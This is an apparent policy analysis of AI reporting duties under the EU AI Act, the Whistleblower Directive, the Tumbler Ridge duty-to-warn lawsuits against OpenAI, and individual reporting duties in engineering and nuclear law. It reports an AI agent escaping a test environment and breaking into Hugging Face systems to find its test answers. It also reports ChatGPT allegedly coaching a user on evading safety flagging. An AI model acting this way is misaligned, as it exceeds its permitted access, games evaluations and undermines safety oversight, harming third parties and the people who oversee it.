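The European Union's AI Act requires a company to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The duty falls on the company, not on the people who work for it. Since 2 August 2026, an older EU law, the Whistleblower Directive, has protected people from retaliation if they report a breach of the Act. It covers contractors, whom California removed from its bill.

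### The two-week notice

Under the provision on the European Commission's page *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies book chips for large training runs months ahead and can calculate the total computation from the number of chips and the weeks booked. So for most of them, the two weeks will start before the model reaches the threshold.

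At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the 1,500 H100s in the Malaysian data centre, for example, would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 195 days. If the Shanghai company rented them for a year to train a single model, it would know from the start that it would pass the threshold. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers outside the EU, so it would apply to the company if the model were put on the EU market. The same training run could therefore need an American export licence and a European notice, but nothing under SB 53.

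The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the company must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate an undeclared model as posing systemic risk.

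### How a notice differs from a licence

A company that files a notice can carry on training, because the Act gives the Commission no power to refuse the run. Under a licensing system, the company would have to wait for approval and might be refused. A company that files no notice breaches the Act's duty to notify, but its training is still lawful. Some proposals for training permits, which a later section covers, would make it illegal to train without a permit.

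An undeclared model is still the closest European case to an unlicensed one. In both cases, a company uses a large amount of computing power without taking a step the law requires, and the regulator may not find out unless an insider reports it. The insider needs to know how much computing went into the model and whether the company sent the notice, but doesn't have to judge whether the model is dangerous.

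A model that never leaves the company is harder to classify. The definitions printed beside the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu describe a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and they exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that keeps a very large model for its own use could therefore argue that it has nothing to declare. That argument is much weaker if the company plans to sell the model, because the duty to give notice applies when the threshold "will be met", and that wording would make little sense if the duty began only at release.

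### Serious incidents and the Code of Practice

Companies with systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days for this. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how a company can comply. METR lists them:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
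|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Major security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Somebody dies | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it.

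The Code is much stricter than SB 53 about stolen weights, because a company that has signed it must report the theft within five days even if nobody is hurt.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and METR also lists xAI. Meta refused to sign. It still has to report serious incidents under the Act, but it must show in some other way that it complies. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory that meets every deadline may therefore still have to prove that it obeyed the Act.

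The incident duty was first tested in the summer of 2026. On 9 July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its own test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases where its models had got into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

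In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report about a later incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

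Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these break-ins, because it generally exempts testing before a model is released. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. This reading is sensible, since the exemption is meant to protect research and Hugging Face was not part of anyone's research, but no court has ruled on it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach.

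### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and keep its formal powers as a fallback.

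The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

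Companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The July amendments left the threshold, the two-week notice, the incident duty and the fines for model providers unchanged. They mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. They also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include most large developers' chatbots. Inspectors may enter the company's premises in the EU and ask staff for oral or written explanations. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring information from an individual, but it applies only when an inspector asks. The company pays the periodic penalties for incomplete answers.

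### How the Whistleblower Directive protects a report

Directive 2019/1937 requires each EU country to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Koivula and Koch explain in a 2025 guide that, to be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and shows a breach the directive covers. She keeps her protection even if the investigation finds nothing.

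She can report inside the company, to a public authority, or to both at once. Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. Authorities also have three months to give feedback, or six in complicated cases.

Going to the press is riskier, because the directive protects a person who goes public in only three cases. The first is when she has already reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The second is when she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public, such as irreversible damage. The third is when she has good reason to expect that an authority would expose her to retaliation or is colluding with the offender. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for going public.

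The directive protects almost anyone who learned of the breach through work: employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants. An engineer who hears about an undeclared model in a job interview could report it, and the company could not lawfully reject her for doing so. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of her report.

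If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as losing her job. The court then presumes the two are connected, and the company must prove that it acted for another reason. Under SB 53, she would first have to prove a connection herself.

The directive does not cover certain national security matters or override a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and a whistleblower may reveal trade secrets only as far as necessary to expose a breach of law. It also does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. That gap is smaller than it was for the OpenAI researchers of 2024, because the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect systemic risks. An employee who thinks that a released model could help someone make a virus can report that the company failed to reduce the risk. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether she would be protected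 if the company used the model only internally.

None of these laws requires an individual to report. The directive protects people who choose to report, and the AI Act places its duties on providers. In theory a provider can be an individual, because the definition includes natural persons. But a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros by an older European Commission estimate, so hardly anyone will have to give the notice personally.

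### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

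For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no specific protection for people who reported breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) warned insiders about this at the time and advised them to see a lawyer before reporting. Under the directive, people who report to an EU body, including through the tool, now have the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

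The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool or what their reports led to. People without a professional connection to the company can use a separate complaints form, but they must identify themselves.

### A contractor in Dublin

A self-employed engineer in Dublin maintains the software that schedules training runs for an AI developer with 300 employees and a turnover of €800 million. On 2 November 2026 his logs show that training for a new model has passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company plans to sell the model across Europe in January. In early December a company lawyer tells him that nobody has told the Commission about the model or intends to.

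The notice was due by 16 November at the latest, and probably months earlier, because the company had booked the chips in spring and knew how large the run would be. The engineer can't be certain that the lawyer is right, but the logs and the lawyer's remark together should give him reasonable grounds.

He could start with the company. If it has merely misunderstood the rule, it can send the notice the same day. But the directive lets companies restrict their internal reporting channel to their own workers, so it may be closed to contractors. The lawyer's remark also suggests that the company has already made up its mind.

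The AI Office's tool is the most direct route, because the Commission alone supervises these models. He can also go to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports to the responsible body. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote their guide before the AI Office's tool existed and before Ireland had named an authority for reports about AI. An Irish official would now have to forward the report to the Commission, so reporting through Ireland would mostly add delay.

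He should not go to a newspaper first, because a missing notice is not in itself an imminent danger and the authorities have not yet had a chance to act. If he reports to the AI Office and hears nothing for three months, or six if the case is complicated, he can go public with much less risk.

Whichever official route the Irish engineer uses, the company may not end his contract because of the report. If it ends the contract a week later, it will have to prove that it had a different reason. The Californian technician who saw someone copying a model's weights was also a contractor, but had no such protection under SB 53. In practice, though, a company can let a contract expire without saying why, and the Irish engineer may have to go to court to make it explain.

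The developer risks a fine of up to €24 million, which is 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit would be €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. For a company about to launch one in January, this may be the more serious threat. The AI Office would probably begin by asking for the missing notice and designate the model itself if the company refused. Any fine must reflect how long the breach lasted, so each week the company waits could increase it.

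## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: must an AI company tell the police about a dangerous user?

California and the EU require AI companies to report certain problems with their models, but neither clearly requires them to report a customer who seems to be planning a murder. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, after its staff discussed whether to call the police, but it had not called them. The victims' families and the province are now asking a federal court in San Francisco to find that OpenAI had a duty to warn, a duty in civil law to alert police or a likely victim to a threat from someone else.

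### From the ban to the shooting

In June 2025 an automated review at OpenAI flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI routinely passed such conversations to a small team of human reviewers. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* explains that the company told the police only if the team found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the posts alarmed employees, who debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but decided that it did not meet the threshold for telling the police.

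The user then opened a second account. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* relays a Mother Jones report that the banned account had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. According to the magazine, ChatGPT later advised her on how to "never get flagged again" by presenting her scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. If that is right, the ban did little to stop her, and the chatbot helped make her harder to detect.

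On 10 February she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Another 27 people were injured. The next day, OpenAI officials met a representative of the provincial government to discuss opening a Canadian office. The meeting had been arranged weeks before, and the province says the officials did not mention the account. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

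OpenAI probably broke no reporting law in June 2025. Canada's privacy legislation allowed, but did not require, a private company to disclose personal information to the authorities if it believed there was a risk of significant harm or that someone would break the law. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it would not have applied anyway, because the 35 people killed or injured are fewer than its definition of catastrophic risk requires.

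### What OpenAI changed and what Canada asked for

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. The meeting disappointed him, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate if the company did not change quickly. Two days later OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Solomon that under its "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol" the company would report the banned account "if it were discovered today", as The Logic quotes her. OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

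BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts over "the past several months". Some of that work therefore probably came before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if the company had already relaxed its criteria by January, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones. Solomon asked for a similar review in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP.

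The published standard has changed less than the letter suggests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April, says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is almost the wording it used before. The change must mostly be in how reviewers apply those words, which outsiders can't easily check.

Federal ministers said they would write any new requirements into two planned bills, on privacy and on online harms. British Columbia asked for national standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for all AI companies. It also wants changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies accountable for crimes that arise from their technology. Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should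 be told about them. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March. Seven families sued in San Francisco in April, and thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, followed on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board filed a complaint there on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court.

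The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the company's leadership overruled them. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to the complaint. It makes eight claims under California law, which include:

- negligently failing to warn the police;
- negligently failing to warn users and the public about known risks;
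- supplying ChatGPT again to somebody OpenAI had banned for violent misuse;
- aiding and abetting a mass shooting;
- publicly undertaking to detect and refer threats, and then doing it carelessly;
- designing a chatbot that validates users and does not reliably refuse.

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, victim services, and demolishing and replacing the school, but has not named a figure. The province's suits to recover public money from tobacco and opioid companies relied on statutes written for the purpose. It has no such statute here and must rely on judge-made law.

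These are all still allegations. OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it closed the account. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, but his apology does not show that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*.

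In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, because the company had not given specific, compelling reasons and much of the material was already public, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court will release the logs on 8 December with some names and the instructions for making weapons removed. The logs should show how specific the threats were, but not what OpenAI's managers said to each other about them.

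The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn or whether the case belongs in California. OpenAI wants the court to send the lawsuits to Canada, where the victims, the police and the mental-health providers are. British Columbia replied in November that the most important evidence (the chat logs and the company's internal review records) is in the United States. Moving the lawsuits could affect whether the claim succeeds, because its main precedent comes from California and a Canadian court would not have to follow it.

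### The therapist's duty in Tarasoff

The precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student at Berkeley, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

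American law does not normally hold people liable for failing to control someone else. In 1976, the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their "special relationship" with the patient. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court held that a patient's confidentiality has to give way when other people are in danger.

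The families and the province need the court to extend this reasoning from a therapist to a software company. Their case has some force. Many people now confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and Corley noted that this user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. OpenAI could read what she wrote, employed people to assess it and could cut off her access. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* had little more control over Poddar. If the allegation about the reviewers is true, OpenAI's own staff recognised the danger, so the plaintiffs don't have to argue that the company should have recognised it.

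Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks current law recognises no special relationship of this kind between a chatbot and its user. According to TechCentral.ie, Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University adds that therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and subject to strict professional standards, while AI companies have neither the expertise nor the accountability. Her point is a good reason not to trust OpenAI's assessments, but a weaker reason to excuse the company from passing on an assessment it has already made.

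The lack of an identifiable victim may be the greater obstacle. In 1980 the same California court heard a case against a county that had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote about a famous mall and never mentioned her old school, a therapist who had heard the same things might well have escaped liability, and a court would need a good reason to expect more of OpenAI.

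The plaintiffs can reply that the 1980 case was about whom to warn. No one could usefully have warned every parent in the neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI only had to call the police, who could have visited one known person. This argument seems right as a matter of common sense, but the court would have to make the law broader than it has been for almost fifty years to accept it.

The claim about a careless undertaking avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on a special relationship. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it badly, but the plaintiffs would generally also have to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on its promise. Reliance would be hard to show if it meant finding a police officer in British Columbia who did less because he expected OpenAI to call. An increase in danger is easier to argue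 if ChatGPT coached the user on how to avoid detection.

Even if a special relationship exists, California courts may refuse to impose a duty for policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants and the consequences for everyone else. Arguments about whether a reporting law would be wise therefore also matter in court.

### Surveillance, context and false alarms

Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, thinks a lower, mandatory reporting threshold would endanger privacy far beyond chatbots. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to watch their emails and report what it found, and he sees no significant difference between an email and a chat. He found OpenAI's high threshold "quite reasonable" from what he had heard of it, and wants companies to publish their standards before anyone writes new ones for them. The sociologist Mike Zajko adds that the police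 lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type, including what they type during mental health crises.

Unlike an email service, which only delivers messages, a chatbot answers them, so a company whose chatbot replies to someone planning an attack is already involved in the conversation. OpenAI also monitors chats whether or not the law requires reports, so a duty to report could be limited to what its reviewers have read. US law already requires online services to report the child sexual abuse images they know of, without requiring them to search for such images. But Geist's worry would remain, because a company that faces a penalty for missing a threat has a reason to scan more and to keep more of what it scans.

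A duty to report only what a company knows can also discourage it from looking. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Global News that social media companies cut their safety teams and found that they could get away with it: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible." A company that must report whatever its reviewers conclude could employ fewer reviewers, or tell them not to write down their conclusions. The law would therefore need to set some minimum standard of review, which brings back part of the surveillance problem.

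The law professor Robert Diab, in an opinion piece for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, argues that AI companies lack the context to recognise a credible threat. Chatbots process huge amounts of violent fiction, anger and speculation every day, and the company sees only the conversation. In this case, the police and mental-health professionals knew about earlier mental-health interventions and concerns about firearms, but OpenAI did not. Diab expects mandatory reporting to produce many poor reports and discourage people from speaking openly to chatbots. He prefers voluntary protocols and more attention to mental-health services. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also doubts that current technology can reliably tell a novelist or a biosecurity researcher from someone planning a crime, at least from single statements. He thinks credible threats show up as patterns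 across several sessions.

A made-up example shows how serious the problem of false alarms is. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts in a year, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone. Its reviewers catch 90 percent of the real threats and wrongly pick out only 2 percent of the other accounts. These rates are generous to the reviewers.

| | Reported to police | Not reported | Total |
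|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 2,000 | about 97,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of some 2,009 reports would be correct, or about one in 223. Real attackers are so rare that even reviewers who wrongly flag few harmless accounts would make far more false reports than true ones. For half of the reports to be right, the reviewers could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless accounts. Banks, which must report suspicious transactions, are also notorious for making too many false reports.

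Reporting may still be worthwhile even if 2,000 of the reports are wasted. If an officer spends two hours on each, they would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly the working year of two people, and the nine real threats could include another school shooting. The greater harm is to the 2,000 people whom police visit because of a short story or a bad night. Some of them will be teenagers who turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to tell anyone. Sharon Bauer, a Toronto privacy lawyer, told Global News that setting the threshold below an "imminent" threat risks stigmatising people like these, though she added that too high a threshold would miss genuine threats and may have done so in this case.

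The calculation also suggests an answer to Diab. He is right that OpenAI did not know about the firearms or the mental-health history, but the police did, and they could have combined that information with OpenAI's if the company had shared it. Suppose that a second check against police records keeps 90 percent of the real threats and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones. About 8 real threats and 100 false ones would remain, so one in 13 or 14 would be real. Officers could then make about a hundred careful visits instead of two thousand hurried ones. The second check helps only if the records add something new, which they would not for a person the police have never met.

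An independent body could make that second check before the police get involved, as some Canadian proposals suggest. Diab objects that this would still depend on companies monitoring private conversations on a large scale. That is true, but they already do so, and the body would at least take the decision away from a company that loses users if it becomes known for calling the police.

None of this proves that a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police already had worrying information about this person, and one more report might have changed nothing, though it might also have prompted a visit at the right moment. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the call would probably have made a difference, and most of the evidence on that point is in British Columbia.

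### What the employees could have done

The employees who wanted to call the police had no legal duty to do it themselves. Misprision of felony applies only after someone has committed a felony, and nobody had. The *Tarasoff* duty, if it applies at all, would most naturally fall on the company, which ran the service and controlled the account. Altman is the only individual defendant in the province's suit.

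The reviewers had little legal protection if they chose to call the police. The permission in Canadian privacy law is for organisations, so a reviewer acting against her employer's decision could not safely rely on it. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may disclose about their users' messages. It makes an exception for life-threatening emergencies, but that also depends on what the provider believes. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, so the act may not be an obstacle, though a confidentiality clause in the reviewer's contract still would be.

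Under California's whistleblower laws, a reviewer who called the RCMP in June 2025 could have lost her job without a remedy, even if she was right about the danger. SB 53 came six months too late, and it protects reports about dangers from the employer's own activities. Section 1102.5 covers only reports about violations of law. A shooting that somebody in Canada might commit is not obviously a violation, and the RCMP may not count as a law enforcement agency under the section.

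The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, might have suited her case better. It would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, which describes quite well a company that knows a user may be about to kill people and only closes the user's account.

Inside the company, a reviewer could have asked for written reasons for the decision, or for a second opinion from someone with experience of threat assessment. Bauer thinks OpenAI's documentation of its reasoning will be important in judging whether it made the right decision. A manager who has to sign an explanation of why a threat isn't imminent will probably think harder about it. The reviewer could also have pressed the company to watch for a second account, which would have affected the privacy only of a person it had already banned.

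If that failed and the reviewer decided to go outside the company, she would have done better to reveal very little. She could have given the police the user's name and location and told them that OpenAI held worrying conversations, without copying the chats. The police could then have checked their own records and asked the company for the rest. Revealing less would have reduced the harm to the user if the reviewer was wrong, and given the company less to complain about, but it would not have made the call protected.

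### A cloud provider with a suspicious customer

A cloud company that suspects a customer of an illegal training run is in some ways in the same position as OpenAI. It sees only part of what the customer is doing, it can close the account, and US law generally doesn't require it to tell the authorities. But the likely offence is using chips or rented computing power without an export licence, and the provider may itself break the law if it knows this and continues the service. OpenAI faced no such risk in June 2025 and could have called the police without incriminating itself.

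*Tarasoff* would provide almost no basis for requiring cloud companies to report suspicious training runs. An unlicensed run in Thailand threatens no identifiable person, and a cloud company is even less like a therapist than a chatbot is. OpenAI's threshold of imminence would not work either. A large run lasts for months, and any harm from the resulting model would come later, so a company that waited for imminent danger would never report anything. A legislature that wants these reports will have to write the duty into law itself.

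False alarms would be much less of a problem. If a provider had 200 customers large enough to need checking, 4 of whom were breaking the rules, and its compliance staff were as accurate as the reviewers above, they would report between 3 and 4 violators and about 4 innocent customers. Nearly half of the reports would be right, compared with one in 223. The difference comes entirely from the share of violators, which is 2 percent here and was 0.01 percent among the flagged accounts. These numbers are invented too, but few customers rent thousands of chips, and a regulator could realistically investigate about eight reports.

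The privacy objection is also weaker. The provider can learn a good deal from billing records and ownership documents without reading anyone's private thoughts. A company that it wrongly reports may have to show an official its contracts, which is unpleasant but far less serious than a police visit to a distressed teenager. But if the provider had to inspect the customer's code or data to learn what the customer was training, Geist's concerns would apply to confidential business information.

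The second ChatGPT account should probably worry cloud companies more than any other part of the case. A suspicious provider that quietly ends a contract protects itself, but the customer can rent the same number of chips from a competitor the next week. The competitor sees only its own machines, so it doesn't know about the first provider's suspicions, and the customer now knows which questions to expect. Unless the first provider tells BIS, or the law lets providers warn each other, each new provider has to discover the problem for itself.

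## Engineers, nuclear suppliers and bankers: where individuals must report

Some laws already put a duty to report on individuals as well as firms. Registered engineers in British Columbia must report colleagues whose work endangers the public. Directors and senior officers of American nuclear suppliers must report dangerous defects, and staff in British banks can go to prison for not reporting suspected money laundering. The three laws fill in the five parts of a duty very differently:

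| | Engineers in British Columbia | US nuclear suppliers | UK banks and similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every registered professional | Directors and responsible officers | Anyone working in the business |
| Trigger | Reasonable and probable grounds to believe a colleague's work may cause significant harm | Information reasonably indicating a serious safety defect or violation | Knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or reasonable grounds for it |
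| Recipient | The colleague's regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The firm's nominated officer or the National Crime Agency |
| Deadline | Promptly | Two days, then 30 days for a written report | As soon as is practicable |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of registration | Civil penalty, or prosecution if wilful | Five years in prison |

### Registered engineers in British Columbia

British Columbia's Professional Governance Act, most of which came into force in February 2021, covers engineers, foresters, biologists and several other professions. Professionals already had an ethical obligation to raise concerns about each other's work. According to the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Duty to Report to Regulatory Bodies*, section 58 of the Act added a legal duty to do so when a colleague's work may seriously damage the environment or endanger people's health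 or safety.

The report goes to the registrar of the body that regulates the colleague, according to *New duty to report supporting materials now available* (2024) from the province's architectural institute, AIBC. An engineer worried about an architect therefore writes to the architects' regulator, not her own. Employers and partners who part ways with a professional over such a danger must also report it, so a firm cannot quietly dismiss a dangerous engineer and leave the next employer to find out. The Act also forbids reprisals against people who report.

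Section 58 covers the conduct of registered professionals, not a dangerous machine or a company whose staff are not registered. The codes of ethics that the Act requires are broader. Under them a professional must report "to the regulatory body and, if applicable, any other appropriate authority", according to the Act as quoted by BCIA, the province's institute of agrologists. The engineers' code applies this duty to dangerous practice by unregistered people and firms, and to practices that may be illegal or unethical.

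British Columbia registers software engineers, so the difference could matter in AI. Suppose a registered software engineer at a cloud company in Vancouver learns that a colleague has rented out chips without the required American licence. Nobody is in obvious danger, so section 58 probably does not apply. But the practice may be illegal, and the code may require her to report it, though a discipline panel might have to decide whether a breach of American export rules counts. An unregistered programmer who knew the same facts would have no such duty.

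A regulator that finds a professional guilty of misconduct can suspend or cancel her registration. But it will rarely be able to punish her for failing to report a danger, because it must learn both that the danger existed and that she knew about it. Usually it will learn this only after an accident, when investigators read the emails of those involved.

### The American engineers' code

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary US association, requires engineers to report in two situations. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". An engineer who knows of an alleged violation of the code must report it to the appropriate professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities.

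This second rule covers only violations of the code, not every breach of the law. Two opinions by the society's ethics board show how danger to the public affects an engineer's duty to report. In one, from 1989, a client told an engineer that an occupied apartment building had electrical and mechanical defects that violated safety codes. The engineer had been hired only to examine the structure and did not tell the authorities. The board concluded that he had acted unethically, despite his promise of confidentiality. In a 1982 case, an engineer at a defence contractor objected to wasteful spending and poor work by subcontractors, but the public was not in danger. The board held that he had an ethical right to take his concerns outside the company but no duty to do so.

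By this reasoning, an engineer who discovers an unlicensed chip rental may report it, but she must do so only if she also has some reason to think the computing is dangerous. A tester who has seen a model guide an amateur through making a virus is in a situation much closer to that of the engineer in the apartment building.

The society can expel a member but cannot stop anyone from working. State licensing boards have that power, and many of them have similar rules. But most states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to have a licence, so most American engineers don't have one that a board could revoke.

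### Nuclear suppliers and the named officer

After a 1974 statute, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote rules, known as Part 21, for reporting defects in nuclear plants and their parts. *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977, with amendments up to 2026) covers plant owners, builders and the firms that supply safety-related parts and services. Directors and each "responsible officer", meaning a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work, must notify the NRC.

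The rule also sets a timetable for getting information to those people. Suppose an inspector at a valve factory completes a document on Monday 2 March 2026 recording that a batch does not match the customer's specifications. The firm has 60 days, until 1 May, to work out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. If it could, the firm must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, by 8 May. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. The NRC would hear of the defect by 10 May at the latest, 69 days after the inspector recorded it.

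A firm that can't finish the evaluation in 60 days must send the NRC an interim report. A supplier that can't evaluate the fault, perhaps because it doesn't know how the customer uses the valve, must tell the customer within five working days of realising this. An officer who actually knows that the NRC has received written notice does not have to repeat it.

Part 21 defines "discovery" as the completion of the first document that identifies the problem. This definition is much easier to apply than the undefined "discovering" in California's SB 53, although it gives a firm some reason to delay documenting a problem.

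An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and anyone who wilfully violates the rule can be prosecuted. An officer may ask somebody else to send the notice but remains responsible for it. The inspector in the factory has no personal duty to call the NRC but may do so. The rule requires firms to post the regulations and their own procedures where staff will see them. Another section of the 1974 statute protects nuclear workers, including contractors' employees, from retaliation.

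The system has depended on firms understanding it. The NRC's inspector general found in 2011 that some plant operators were not reporting defects under Part 21, because they misread how it fitted with their other reporting duties. The NRC had gone years without fining an operator for failing to report defects.

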